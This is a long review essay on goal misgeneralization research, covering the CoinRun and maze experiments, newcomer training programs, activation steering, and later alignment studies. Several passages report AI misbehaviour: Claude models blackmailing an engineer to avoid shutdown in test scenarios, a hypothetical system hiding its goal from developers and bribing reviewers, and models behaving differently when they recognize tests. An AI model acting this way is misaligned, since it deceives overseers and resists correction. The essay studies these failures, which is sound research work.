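Training trees directly made a large difference in Marton's tests on standard control tasks. Trees fitted to trained networks scored about 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations below those networks, depending on tree size. SYMPOL showed almost no such drop because it acts with the same tree it trains. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes after redundant branches were removed.

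For the case study, Marton used DistShift, a small grid game in which an agent must avoid lava and reach a goal square. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. The SYMPOL agent solved the game consistently, but its tree contained little more than two rules: keep an empty square on the left, which makes the agent follow the wall, and don't step into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal or to find a way around lava. When Marton moved the goal and the lava to random positions, the agent got stuck. Retraining with random positions produced a tree that included checks for the goal, and the agent solved the altered levels.

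Marton presents this as goal misgeneralization, but an agent that gets stuck looks more like a capability failure. Following a wall also resembles the reactive behavior that Orseau and colleagues classified as a device. It is safer to conclude that the agent had not learned the general task, and that someone could discover this by inspecting the tree before running any altered levels. Marton reports that neural-network policies behaved the same way in the altered levels, but nobody could have found the problem by inspecting their weights.

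Reading a tree doesn't require a list of possible proxy goals, but the reader must understand the task well enough to notice that something is missing. Reading the tree also doesn't correct the agent. The correction was to randomize the positions of the goal and the lava, much as the 2021 team had done with the coin. The tree showed what needed to vary, but in DistShift this was already known, because its designers had fixed those positions to test for misgeneralization.

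The method suits tasks with a modest number of meaningful inputs, such as the object in a neighboring square or the speed of a cart. Marton lists images, text, and trees more than about ten levels deep among the unsolved cases. Each CoinRun image consists of 12,288 numbers. A tree could test whether the pixel in row 30 and column 41 is redder than some threshold, but a reader would learn very little from the result, because the same coin covers different pixels from one moment to the next. To get a readable tree, someone would first have to convert the image into a list of objects and positions. If that list left out the coin, no tree built on it could show that the agent was ignoring the coin.

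## Why these projects were within reach of newcomers

People new to alignment research did much of the work described so far. They included a camp team, a software developer at the end of a six-week course, and two master's students. Most started from games, code or trained agents that others had made public.

### How the 2021 paper was made

Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco, Jacob Pfau, James Le and Lee Sharkey began the CoinRun project as a team at AI Safety Camp in 2021. According to Holton and Yagudin, who assessed the camp for the consultancy Arb Research, its teams work with a research mentor for a few weeks and then write up their findings.

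Some of the team's questions came from other people. Hubinger came up with the maze with the cheese in the corner, and Barnett came up with keys and chests. Hubinger and Shah, who had both wanted to see such an experiment since 2019, gave guidance and feedback throughout, so they could tell the team early on whether a design would satisfy them.

The team also had help with the code, which it based on a public program that Hojoon Lee had written in 2020 for training Procgen agents in PyTorch, a free machine learning library. Max Chiswick, one of the camp's organizers, helped adapt the program, and Jacob Hilton helped with the interpretability tools from his earlier study of a CoinRun network. In the preprint, the team credited its funding to AI Safety Camp and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. In its forum post, it named the camp and the grantmaker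 Open Philanthropy instead, and it gave no amounts in either place.

The preprint and the post came out in 2021. Koch and colleagues also had a version at the ICML conference that year, though only Langosco and Sharkey are named in its listing. The full conference paper followed in 2022.

The extra year changed the paper considerably. In the preprint, the team had written that formally defining an agent's objective was outside the project's scope, but Laurent Orseau of DeepMind later joined and tested a definition on a grid. David Krueger also joined and proposed varying the region where the cheese could appear. In 2021 the team had said that the actor and critic both favored the proxy goal, but the 2022 paper shows that they had learned different goals. The newcomers had their main demonstration within a year of starting, but some of the most informative follow-up work came later, with more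 experienced collaborators.

The author list also changed. The Cambridge Machine Learning Group's page *Lauro Langosco di Langosco* lists the ICML authors as Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau and Krueger. Le, who was on the original team, and Orseau are missing.

Orseau had worked on small test environments before, as a co-author of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017). The paper presented a suite of simple reinforcement learning environments, each of which illustrates a safety problem. Some test whether people can safely interrupt the agent. Others test whether the agent avoids side effects, exploits a flawed reward, or behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. All eight authors worked at DeepMind.

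The suite came out almost two years before Hubinger asked for his experiment, so a lack of small safety environments can't explain why nobody had run it. More likely, researchers lacked a game with enough varied levels for an agent to learn a general skill, like the games in Procgen.

### What a training run cost

Each agent trained for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one Nvidia V100, a data-center GPU. Google Cloud's *GPU pricing* lists the V100 at $2.48 an hour, or about $74 for a run. AIwire (2018) reported the same rate when Google introduced the chip, so it probably applied in 2021 too. Machines that Google could interrupt cost half as much, so a run would cost about $37 if the training program could save its progress and resume.

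Google's rate covers only the GPU, but the game runs on ordinary processors. Amazon rents a complete machine with one V100 and eight virtual processors for $3.06 an hour, according to Vantage's price-tracking page *p3.2xlarge*. A run on that machine would cost about $92.

The team trained CoinRun agents with ten random seeds, as well as the 15 maze agents that Mini's team later chose from. If each of these 25 agents took 30 hours, training them took 750 GPU-hours and cost roughly $1,900 to $2,300. This estimate leaves out the agents trained with a few misplaced coins, the color and shape agent, keys and chests, and any failed attempts. Even if those doubled the cost, the total would be less than $5,000.

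The five participants' time was probably worth more than the computing. A team of five working the 10 hours a week that the camp expected in 2026 would put in about 650 hours over three months. The organizers' cheapest budget for a later edition included no stipends for participants, so a project like this can look inexpensive partly because most of the labor is unpaid.

Small budgets still restricted what people could study. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained a thousand agents in a simplified version of the color and shape maze, which took about 670 GPU-hours, or less than $1,700 at Google's V100 rate. Training them in the original maze would have taken 40,000 GPU-hours, or almost $100,000. The discovery that agents with different seeds can follow different cues depended on this saving.

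### The projects compared

| Project | People and supervision | Computing | Reused material | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, maze, and keys and chests, 2021 | Five camp participants; guidance from Hubinger and Shah, later joined by Krueger and Orseau | About 30 GPU-hours per agent | Procgen, public training code, designs proposed in 2019 | Preprint, then ICML paper |
| Inside the maze network, 2023 | Mini, Grietzer and teammates; mentored by Turner | No new training for the main experiments | Maze agents from 2021 | Forum posts, paper, open-source tools |
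| Maze capstone, 2023 | Betley; mentored by Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese | No new training | One maze agent from 2021, tools from Mini's team | Forum post |
| Color against shape, 2023 | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | About 40 GPU-minutes per agent, over 1,000 agents | Code from 2021 | Paper |
| Heist network | One master's student; supervised by Jonathan Shock | About 800 million steps for one network | Procgen, network design from OpenAI's CoinRun study | Thesis |
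| Minimax regret, 2025 | Abdel Sadek and coauthors, including Krueger | Up to 1.5 billion steps per agent | Game designs from 2021, rebuilt to run faster | Conference paper, open-source library |

Karim Abdel Sadek is an example of a well-supported newcomer. According to ERA Fellowship's *Our Fellows*, he was a master's student at the University of Amsterdam whose earlier research was in theoretical computer science.

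### What made the projects feasible

All six projects began with a question that somebody else had raised, so the researchers didn't have the hard task of deciding what was worth asking. The 2021 team started from proposals made in 2019, Betley took up what Mini's team had left unexplained, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek wanted to know why an agent had followed color. But well over a year passed after the 2019 proposals before anyone published the experiment. Evidently it also needed a suitable game and people with time to spend on it.

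Every project also used open code. Hubinger had expected a long search for an environment, but Procgen spared the 2021 team most of it. But reusing code means inheriting its flaws, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found with the vanishing line in the color and shape test.

Only two of the projects depended on trained agents that others had released. Retraining 15 maze agents would have taken about 450 GPU-hours, or $1,100 at Google's rate, so reusing them saved a modest amount of money. For Betley, saving time mattered far more. The course scheduled 24 days of teaching in six weeks, leaving about six working days for a final project, and a single training run could have taken more than one of them. He also knew from the start that the agent showed the behavior he wanted to explain. The disadvantage of reusing agents is that both maze projects concentrated on the same network.

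The failure was also easy to see. One reader of the team's forum post liked the videos because they made it obvious that the agent was doing something foolish, and suggested cutting them into clips of 5 to 10 seconds that people would share. The team had hoped its examples would draw attention to inner alignment the way CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, had drawn attention to badly written rewards. Researchers can also learn from a few minutes of video whether an agent dies, gets stuck or runs past the coin, but video is much less help in finding the cause. For example, a video of an agent walking to a yellow gem instead of a line looks the same whether the agent prefers yellow or can't see the line.

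For that reason the projects also needed countable outcomes. Betley, for example, could test an edit by counting how often the mouse found the cheese. Keys and chests has no measure this simple. Of the five later projects in the table, four used a maze with one target or a choice between two, and only Abdel Sadek and his coauthors also used keys and chests. This pattern fits the idea that countable outcomes attract newcomers, but five projects are too few to establish it.

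Experienced help was as important as any of these features. At least five of the six projects had a mentor, supervisor or senior collaborator. The newcomers also weren't beginners in every respect. Betley, for example, was already an experienced software developer. The projects were within reach of technically capable people who had someone to ask for help, a narrower group than newcomers in general.

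The comparison includes only projects that people finished and published. Other newcomers may have started from an open question, public code and a countable outcome and still ended up with nothing to report. Without those cases, the table can show what successful projects had in common but not how much any one feature raised the chance of success.

### How training courses steered people toward this work

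Betley's course, ARENA, taught both of the subjects his project needed. Its 2023 edition spent eight days on language-model architecture and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute what they do, and seven days on reinforcement learning, including PPO. O'Rourke and McDougall say the curriculum drew on a deep learning course by Jacob Hilton, who also wrote the 2020 study of a CoinRun network. They say much of the interpretability chapter came from open-source material by the researcher Neel Nanda.

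O'Rourke and McDougall say they spend so much of the course on interpretability because researchers quickly find out whether an idea works, there are many open problems, and the work doesn't require a lot of prior knowledge or computing power. The maze projects had much the same advantages. O'Rourke and McDougall add that interpretability is popular with new researchers partly because programs like ARENA have produced so much teaching material for it, and that they plan to give other parts of AI safety more attention.

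The number of newcomers who chose these projects is weak evidence that the projects were especially suitable. Some would have chosen them because they had just learned the methods. Participants rated the interpretability chapter highest, with a median of 9 out of 10 for structure, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning. If the teaching material for another topic had been equally good, some participants might have worked on that instead.

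### What the assessment of AI Safety Camp found

The organizers of AI Safety Camp commissioned Holton and Yagudin to estimate how many researchers the camp produces. In early 2024, Holton and Yagudin concluded that 5 to 10 percent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

The estimate rests mainly on the careers of 101 people who attended the fourth to sixth camps, all of which took place online. Holton and Yagudin found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterward, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. They excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left 8 people, or 7.9 percent of the 101.

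Under this rule, the CoinRun paper would not qualify any of its authors as a new researcher, although the organizers list it among the camp's important publications. The rule also misses people who moved into safety work that doesn't lead to publications. But everyone at the camp was already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. These errors affect the estimate in opposite directions, and the data can't show which is larger.

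The sample is also small. With 8 cases out of 101, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 4 to 15 percent from sampling error alone. Holton and Yagudin give a narrower range with only 70 percent confidence, which reasonably allows for sampling error but leaves little room for mistakes in judging why someone changed careers.

They also surveyed past participants, and 24 replied, about a tenth of everyone who had ever attended. Four respondents, or 16.7 percent, said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp was not pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate among all attendees would be 1.6 percent.

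A simple calculation shows how easily such a survey can mislead. Let $p$ be the true share of participants for whom the camp was pivotal, and suppose they are $k$ times as likely to reply as the others. The share among the replies will then be

$$\frac{kp}{kp + (1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 7.9 percent, a $k$ of only about 2.3 is enough to produce the survey's 16.7 percent. People whose careers changed because of a camp could well be twice as willing to answer its questions.

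These uncertainties also affect the cost estimate. It assumes 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, which puts the cost of each new researcher between $6,000 and $60,000. Holton and Yagudin emphasize a middle range of $12,000 to $30,000. They compare this with an average of $53,000 a year for grants that help individuals build their skills, but note that such grants often support people at a later stage.

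### Objections to the assessment

The most obvious concern is whether the assessment was independent. The camp paid Arb $10,000 for it, both of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and the directors and organizers could comment before publication. Holton, who led the investigation, had no such connection, and the assessment discloses the conflict. But in a public discussion of the camp's funding, one participant argued that people very rarely strongly criticize whoever is paying them. An organizer replied that the payment was one-time and that the organizers had asked for an honest evaluation.

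The organizers' list of alumni achievements has a related problem. A single success can produce several entries if alumni found organizations and then hire people they know from the camp. The organizers credit alumni with founding several organizations, including Arb itself. They also count two founders of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and four people who got jobs there. The jobs are real, but the entries aren't independent evidence that the training works.

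Other critics questioned whether the camp's past is a good guide to its future. A commenter on the assessment objected to treating all the camps as one program, since their format, leadership and participants had differed so much. A grant evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, had recommended against funding a later camp. The evaluator wrote in the funding discussion that project leads after 2021 seemed markedly weaker than earlier ones. The CoinRun project belonged to the earlier period, which the evaluator thought well of.

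The organizers answered that the later camps had a different purpose. They accept less well-known project leaders, require a written plan from each, and expect them to take an active part in the work. This lets the camps admit many people for whom more selective programs have no room. It may be a good use of money, but it makes the 2021 team, which Hubinger and Shah advised, a poor example of what a participant should now expect.

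It is also unclear which program deserves the credit. A commenter from MATS, the mentoring program in which Mini and Grietzer worked with Turner, pointed out that many people pass through several programs. One alumnus described going from AI Safety Camp to an open research community, then to MATS, and then to independent research with a grant. If each program counts such a person as a success, the field will appear to gain more researchers than it does. The same commenter thought that MATS mainly speeds up people who might have entered the field anyway, a benefit the assessment did not measure.

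One alum wrote that the camp had mainly given them permission to try, by encouraging them and giving them a clearer idea of what the work involved. They guessed that perhaps a quarter of their group had needed this. For such people, a small experiment with a definite answer may be useful even if the result is unimportant, because it lets them find out whether they can do research.

The camp still runs, at a much larger scale than a single team of five. Its tenth edition ran from January to April 2025, and the camp reported that projects had led to papers, further grants and full-time jobs, but not for what share of participants (AI Safety Camp, 2025). Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *AI Safety Camp 11 (Virtual Edition 2026)* lists 27 projects for 2026 and 43 AI safety jobs that alumni have obtained over the years. Because the job total is cumulative, it doesn't show the success rate.

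### What ARENA's surveys add

ARENA has published more detailed figures, but most of them are participants' own judgments. After the 2023 course, all 16 respondents agreed, 14 of them strongly, that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. Of the 15 who answered a question about the final project, 12 said it had given them a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them better for it. OpenAI had hired one participant by the time O'Rourke and McDougall wrote their report.

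They acknowledged that the survey did not measure what participants would have learned without the course, and they wanted a better way to judge final projects by originality, depth and whether others could reproduce the results. Betley's project impressed them, but they had selected it as one of the best, so it is little evidence of what a typical project was like.

By 2026, the ARENA course had become much harder to get into. It received 571 applications for the edition that ran from late May to late June, up from about 370 for the previous one. Of the 26 people who completed the later edition, 12 had or were pursuing a doctorate, and 8 already had experience in AI safety. On average, participants rated their confidence in building a PPO agent at 2.9 out of 10 before the course and 7.6 afterward. They estimated that learning all the material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks instead of five.

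Participants' confidence rose a lot, in line with what the course teaches, but this doesn't show how well they could run an experiment like the one with CoinRun, since nobody tested them at the end. The estimate of time saved is also a guess, because it depends on how long they would have taken without the course. However, one participant plausibly said that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

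Six of the 26 participants had a full-time position in AI safety due to start within four months, but all six had secured it before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, two of them as a direct result of the course or the shared office where it took place.

Earlier editions show the same pattern. According to ARENA, most of the people who had job offers at the end of the spring 2025 course already had them at the start. After the autumn course that year, ARENA counted four people with confirmed offers to begin or continue full-time safety work and 23 who were applying or planning to apply. The course may well have made some participants better at their jobs or more likely to find one, but ARENA would have to follow them after the course ended to find out.

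### Where the original authors went

Lee Sharkey has had the most visible career of the five original team members. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he worked as a research engineer at the AI safety company Conjecture, where he studied sparse autoencoders, then cofounded Apollo Research and became its chief strategy officer. He is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, an interpretability company, where his team develops methods for splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms. Filan (2025) interviewed him about the first of these methods in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, shortly after he left Apollo.

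The subject of Sharkey's research has stayed fairly constant. On his forum profile, he lists his main research interests as mechanistic interpretability and inner alignment, and the CoinRun project involved both. The project may not have set him on this path, since people who already care about inner alignment are the most likely to join a project on it, and someone capable of cofounding a research organization might have found another way into the field.

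Langosco's Cambridge page shows that he was connected with an academic machine learning group around the time of the conference paper, but not what he did later. A fair account of how the team fared would have to give equal attention to Koch, Pfau and Le. Le is particularly easy to overlook because the name is not on the ICML author list.

The CoinRun team is well known because its project succeeded, so its members are a poor sample of the people who try such projects. Program surveys have the same weakness. MATS's 2025 alumni survey received 123 replies, and the published analysis describes the respondents as heavily skewed toward people who had stayed engaged or done well.

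A better estimate would compare everyone who started, including those who dropped out or published nothing, with similar people who never took part. ARENA could draw a comparison group from the more than 500 people it turned down in 2026. It could follow applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a place and compare how many in each group were doing safety research two years later. The difference would be better evidence of the course's effect than any number of individual careers.

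## What the experiments contributed to later research on inner alignment and interpretability

These projects' effect on research is easier to trace than their effect on careers, because researchers cite the work they build on. But a citation doesn't show that the later work depended on the earlier result. The idea of goal misgeneralization predates the CoinRun experiment, and several groups developed activation steering independently of the maze experiments.

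### A name for the failure

Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of the problem back to 2016, when writers used names such as "optimization daemons". In 2018 Jan Leike and his coauthors described a "reward-result gap" between what developers optimize a model for and what it appears to optimize. Hubinger's 2019 theory paper was among the first to separate failures of goals from failures of skill. The 2021 team first called the problem "objective robustness failure", a term Hubinger had also used in a 2020 post on terminology.

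The team switched to Shah's term partly because "objective" in the old name could mean either the reward that designers write or whatever the agent ends up pursuing, so readers could confuse the problem with badly written rewards. Ramanauskas and Şimşek, Trinh's team and Abdel Sadek's team then used "goal misgeneralization" in the titles of their papers. This is unsurprising, because all three groups were working with the 2021 games or close relatives of them. The 2026 paper by Friedl and colleagues is better evidence that the concept has spread, because it is about honest reporting by AI systems and has no connection to the games.

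The experiments were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization in trained networks. They also shifted researchers' attention to what a model does in new situations and away from whether it searches internally, which nobody knew how to detect.

### Does a CoinRun agent have a goal?

The 2021 team did not claim to have shown mesa-optimization, which Langosco and colleagues treat as a separate phenomenon. A model that searches internally might pursue the right objective by unacceptable means, as when a prediction system causes the events it predicted. It might also deceive people in situations just like those it trained on, whereas goal misgeneralization by definition appears only in situations that differ from training. Langosco and colleagues concede that the distinction may disappear under a broad enough definition of mesa-optimization.

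Shah and colleagues also define goals by behavior. They count a model's behavior as consistent with a goal in a given setting if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or want to reach it. Several goals can fit the same behavior, and which ones fit can change from one setting to another, so the agent may have no single "real" goal.

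Unlike the 2021 team's definition, theirs also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that tuning it to do the task would take much less time than training a new model. A CoinRun agent doesn't automatically meet this condition, because an agent that has never had to turn around may lack the skill to fetch a coin behind it. In the ACE experiment, a short period of extra training clearly raised the agent's success rate in altered levels, which is some evidence that it could learn the skill quickly.

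The CoinRun agent could be described as having no goal, only a habit of moving right and jumping over things. A level where the only way to the end led left at first would test this, because an agent with the goal of reaching the end would turn left, while one with only the habit would get stuck. Ordinary CoinRun levels contain no such detours, but mazes are full of them, so an agent that finds its way to the corner of a maze is better evidence of a learned goal than the more famous CoinRun agent.

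The basic CoinRun test can't show whether an agent would find new routes to a wrong goal or just repeat a habit. This matters for safety because an agent that finds new routes could do more harm.

### Correct feedback and the wrong goal

The main argument of Shah and colleagues applies to any learning system. Training selects one function from a large family by scoring each on the training data. If two functions score equally well there but behave differently elsewhere, which one training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting weights. Developers can therefore give correct feedback on every training example and still get a model that pursues a goal they didn't intend.

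One of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers wrote a prompt instructing it to give the value of an expression, such as j + o − 6, once all the variables were known. The prompt included ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, in which a computer asks the user for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when the user asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user supplied the value.

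The sample dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question, then answer". Gopher followed the second rule, although no one had rewarded it for doing so or changed its weights. The example supports the argument about ambiguity, but calling this behavior a "goal" is generous, because a model that continues a pattern of question and answer would behave the same way.

Another of their examples is relevant to the objection that an agent more intelligent than the CoinRun one would notice its mistake. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. It learned to follow a partner that knew the order, and to remember the order after the partner left. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. Unlike the CoinRun agent, it had a memory, and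 its input included the negative rewards it was getting, but its training had never required it to stop following a partner. A system that could reason like a scientist might still do better.

Shah and colleagues are less sure about a third case, in which InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. This could be goal misgeneralization if the training had consisted mostly of harmless questions, for which an informative answer was always right. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. Small games keep an advantage over language models for studying goal misgeneralization, because in a game like CoinRun anyone can check that the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin.

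Shah and colleagues extend the argument, more speculatively, to very capable systems. They imagine one system that does its task as intended and another that has a different goal but predicts that its developers will shut it down if it misbehaves. Both act identically in training, so no score based on that behavior can distinguish them. In a more detailed story, a programming system has the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button that accepts its code, and it eventually steals money to bribe them. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but they know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. They leave the question of how likely one is to future research.

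### From the cheese vector to language models

Activation steering has a better documented link to the 2021 agents. In January 2023, Turner had seen the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, and he gave a 60 percent chance that similar arithmetic could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35 percent in early March after several other vectors had failed in the maze network. Five days later, he raised it to 65 percent because of new results and related work by others.

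*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called Activation Addition. Turner, Mini and Monte MacDiarmid also coauthored the maze paper. When the team first announced the method, it described the cheese and top-right vectors as earlier uses of the same idea. The maze project therefore very likely led this team to try steering language models.

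A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Every layer of the network adds something to these lists. To steer the model, a researcher chooses two short prompts that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate", and runs the model on each as far as some layer $l$. With $h_+$ and $h_-$ for the numbers at that point, the steering vector is

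$$h_A = h_+ - h_-.$$

The researcher then runs the model on the user's text, adds $c\,h_A$ to the activations at layer $l$, and runs the remaining layers as usual. The coefficient $c$ sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose the text is "I hate you because" and, for simplicity, each token has just one number. Before layer 6, the number is 7 for "Love" and 4 for "Hate", so the steering vector is the difference, 3. With a coefficient of 5, the researcher adds 15. If the number for "I", the first word of the text, was 2, it is now 17. The other words keep their numbers at this layer, but later layers use the altered number when they process the rest of the text. In OpenAI's GPT-2-XL, each token has 1,600 numbers, and the edit changes them all at once.

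Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the steering vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues picked the best of three attempts for such examples and left out one of their twelve showcase vectors because its results were unimpressive.

When the model was steered with a vector for weddings at the best layer, more than 90 percent of its completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2 percent normally. The same kind of vector had a negligible effect on the model's answers to unrelated factual questions. In another test, Meta's LLaMA-3 had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised its success rate from 42 to 67 percent, but also made its text about two and a half times as disfluent by the team's measure. Steering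 reduced the toxicity of LLaMA-3's text by only 5 percent.

The method also failed in some cases. The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write in French and didn't find one. A reader later built one for a smaller version of the model, which then produced nonsense that resembled French. Neither model could write coherent French even without steering, and Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can give a model a new skill.

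They speculate that the method changes which goals and priorities are active in the model. The maze results are a reason for caution, since subtracting the cheese vector mostly kept information about the cheese from reaching the rest of the network. The team originally called its technique "algebraic value editing". When one reader objected that nobody knew what a model's values were, Turner had already begun to drop the name for that reason. He thought the edits might do anything from superficially changing style to easily switching a model's priorities on and off.

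### Steering before and after the maze

Turner and colleagues credit others with much of the idea. Researchers had used arithmetic on word representations to solve analogies in 2013, and had added "smile vectors" to image generators by 2016. In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and coauthors steered a language model's activations using a separate classifier. In 2022 Nishant Subramani and coauthors extracted steering vectors from a language model, but they had to run an optimization procedure for each one, which Activation Addition replaced with a subtraction.

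Kenneth Li and coauthors independently developed a similar method in 2023, Inference-Time Intervention, to make models answer more truthfully. They needed dozens of examples to compute a vector, while Turner's team could use a single pair of prompts. Given how much similar work was under way elsewhere, language-model steering would almost certainly have developed without the maze experiments. Those experiments can be credited at most with starting one of several lines of work, though Turner may be right that researchers cite the maze and GPT-2 papers too rarely.

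A single pair of prompts can differ in ways the researcher didn't intend, so in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged the difference in activations over many pairs of examples of a behavior, such as factual and invented answers. They added the result at every position after the user's prompt. The method descended from the maze work, and its coauthors included Turner and Hubinger, who had asked for the CoinRun experiment.

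Steering has since become its own research field. *SteerVLM* (2025) applies it to models that process images as well as text. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) cites Activation Addition alongside methods that compute a new vector for each input or edit only selected layers.

Researchers also use steering to investigate models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discusses Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model showed no misaligned behavior in Anthropic's tests, but it had recognized that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers used steering to suppress that recognition, the model misbehaved more often. The steering changed the model's belief about its situation, which resembles hiding the cheese more than changing the mouse's goal. This was useful because it showed how the model might act when it did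 not think anyone was testing it.

The two largest company teams in the field have both moved toward this kind of practical work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The maze project had also produced a usable edit long before anyone could explain the whole network, but neither team credits the project with prompting its change.

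### Later work by the same people

Lee Sharkey's work on the 2021 project was similar to what he does now. He suggested using Procgen, thought of the CoinRun demonstration, and ran the attribution maps and most of the comparison between actor and critic. In 2025 he and Bilal Chughtai led the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their coauthors included Joseph Bloom, who had mentored Betley's maze project, and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, one of the camp organizers the CoinRun team had thanked. Jacob Pfau, also on the 2021 team, co-wrote a 2024 paper on steering language models without side effects.

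Jan Betley, the developer who studied the maze network's "up" channel, was later the first author of *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). He and his coauthors fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers in conversations unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The effect did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

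In both projects, Betley studied what a model learns from examples that fit more than one explanation, but the methods and networks were very different. In the maze, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the feedback was correct, whereas Betley's team deliberately trained GPT-4o on bad behavior and found that it spread. The later study did not depend on the maze result, and the shared subject is not evidence that one project led to the other.

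### What carries over in Claude's training

Anthropic has studied the same question in its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), including Hubinger, investigated why the Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid a shutdown.

They concluded that Claude's safety training had left a gap. The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, but in the scenarios the model acted on its own and used tools such as email. Without relevant training, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from human writing about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In one test scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

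The team then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training examples | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| AI faces a similar temptation and doesn't give in | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
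| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because the AI in those examples faces no temptation and uses no tools. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, misbehavior rose to 19 percent. Training on the advice examples also improved the model's results in broader audits, while training directly on similar temptations did not.

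Training on examples that resembled the test helped CoinRun agents more than it helped Claude. A few misplaced coins in training removed most of the CoinRun failure, but about 10,000 examples of Claude resisting temptation reduced its failures by only a third. One reason may be that a misplaced coin directly separates the two candidate goals. An AI could decline to blackmail someone for many reasons, and training on the action alone leaves unclear which of them should apply elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining the reasons helps, but acknowledge they don't fully understand why their methods work.

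Earlier training can also determine which lesson a model takes from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on the earlier documents. Brown and Young found something similar in their maze agents, whose first goal influenced what they learned from the second. The similarity is encouraging for people who use small agents to form hypotheses, although training on documents about values is very different from training on red diamonds.

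Despite these successes, Anthropic's Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect it only in a narrow range of contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov's team, which had found that particular kinds of training transferred well but one hardly transferred at all.

### How far the games apply to language models

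Gopher's needless questions and the InstructGPT case are the right kind of evidence for extending the 2021 team's main conclusion to language models, but the first is trivial and the second is ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues also suggest that if complex tasks contain many proxies, what advanced systems will pursue may be very hard to predict, and that such systems might resist being shut down, but experiments on a simulated mouse or a platform game could not establish this.

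Turner thinks his maze agent had learned several goals, so he rejects the simple view that training gives a model one goal. If language models are similar, it may be a mistake to ask which single wrong goal a model has learned.

Other readers doubt that language models misgeneralize by default. One saw the success of the advice examples as support for the view that these models generalize good behavior correctly on their own. Another replied that the training might only have made Claude more likely to think it was in an alignment test rather than a silly role-play. Kutasov's team had used models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have remembered it, but they could still have guessed that a scenario was a test.

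In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted in November 2025, Hubinger wrote that most current language models seemed to him "pretty well aligned", but that he remained very worried about future ones. Shah's second imagined system helps explain how someone can hold both views, since a capable model that hid a different goal would also look well aligned.

Current models often write out their reasoning, which gives researchers an advantage they lacked with the CoinRun agent. Lindsey reports that this advantage may be shrinking, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He gives this as a reason to monitor activations directly.
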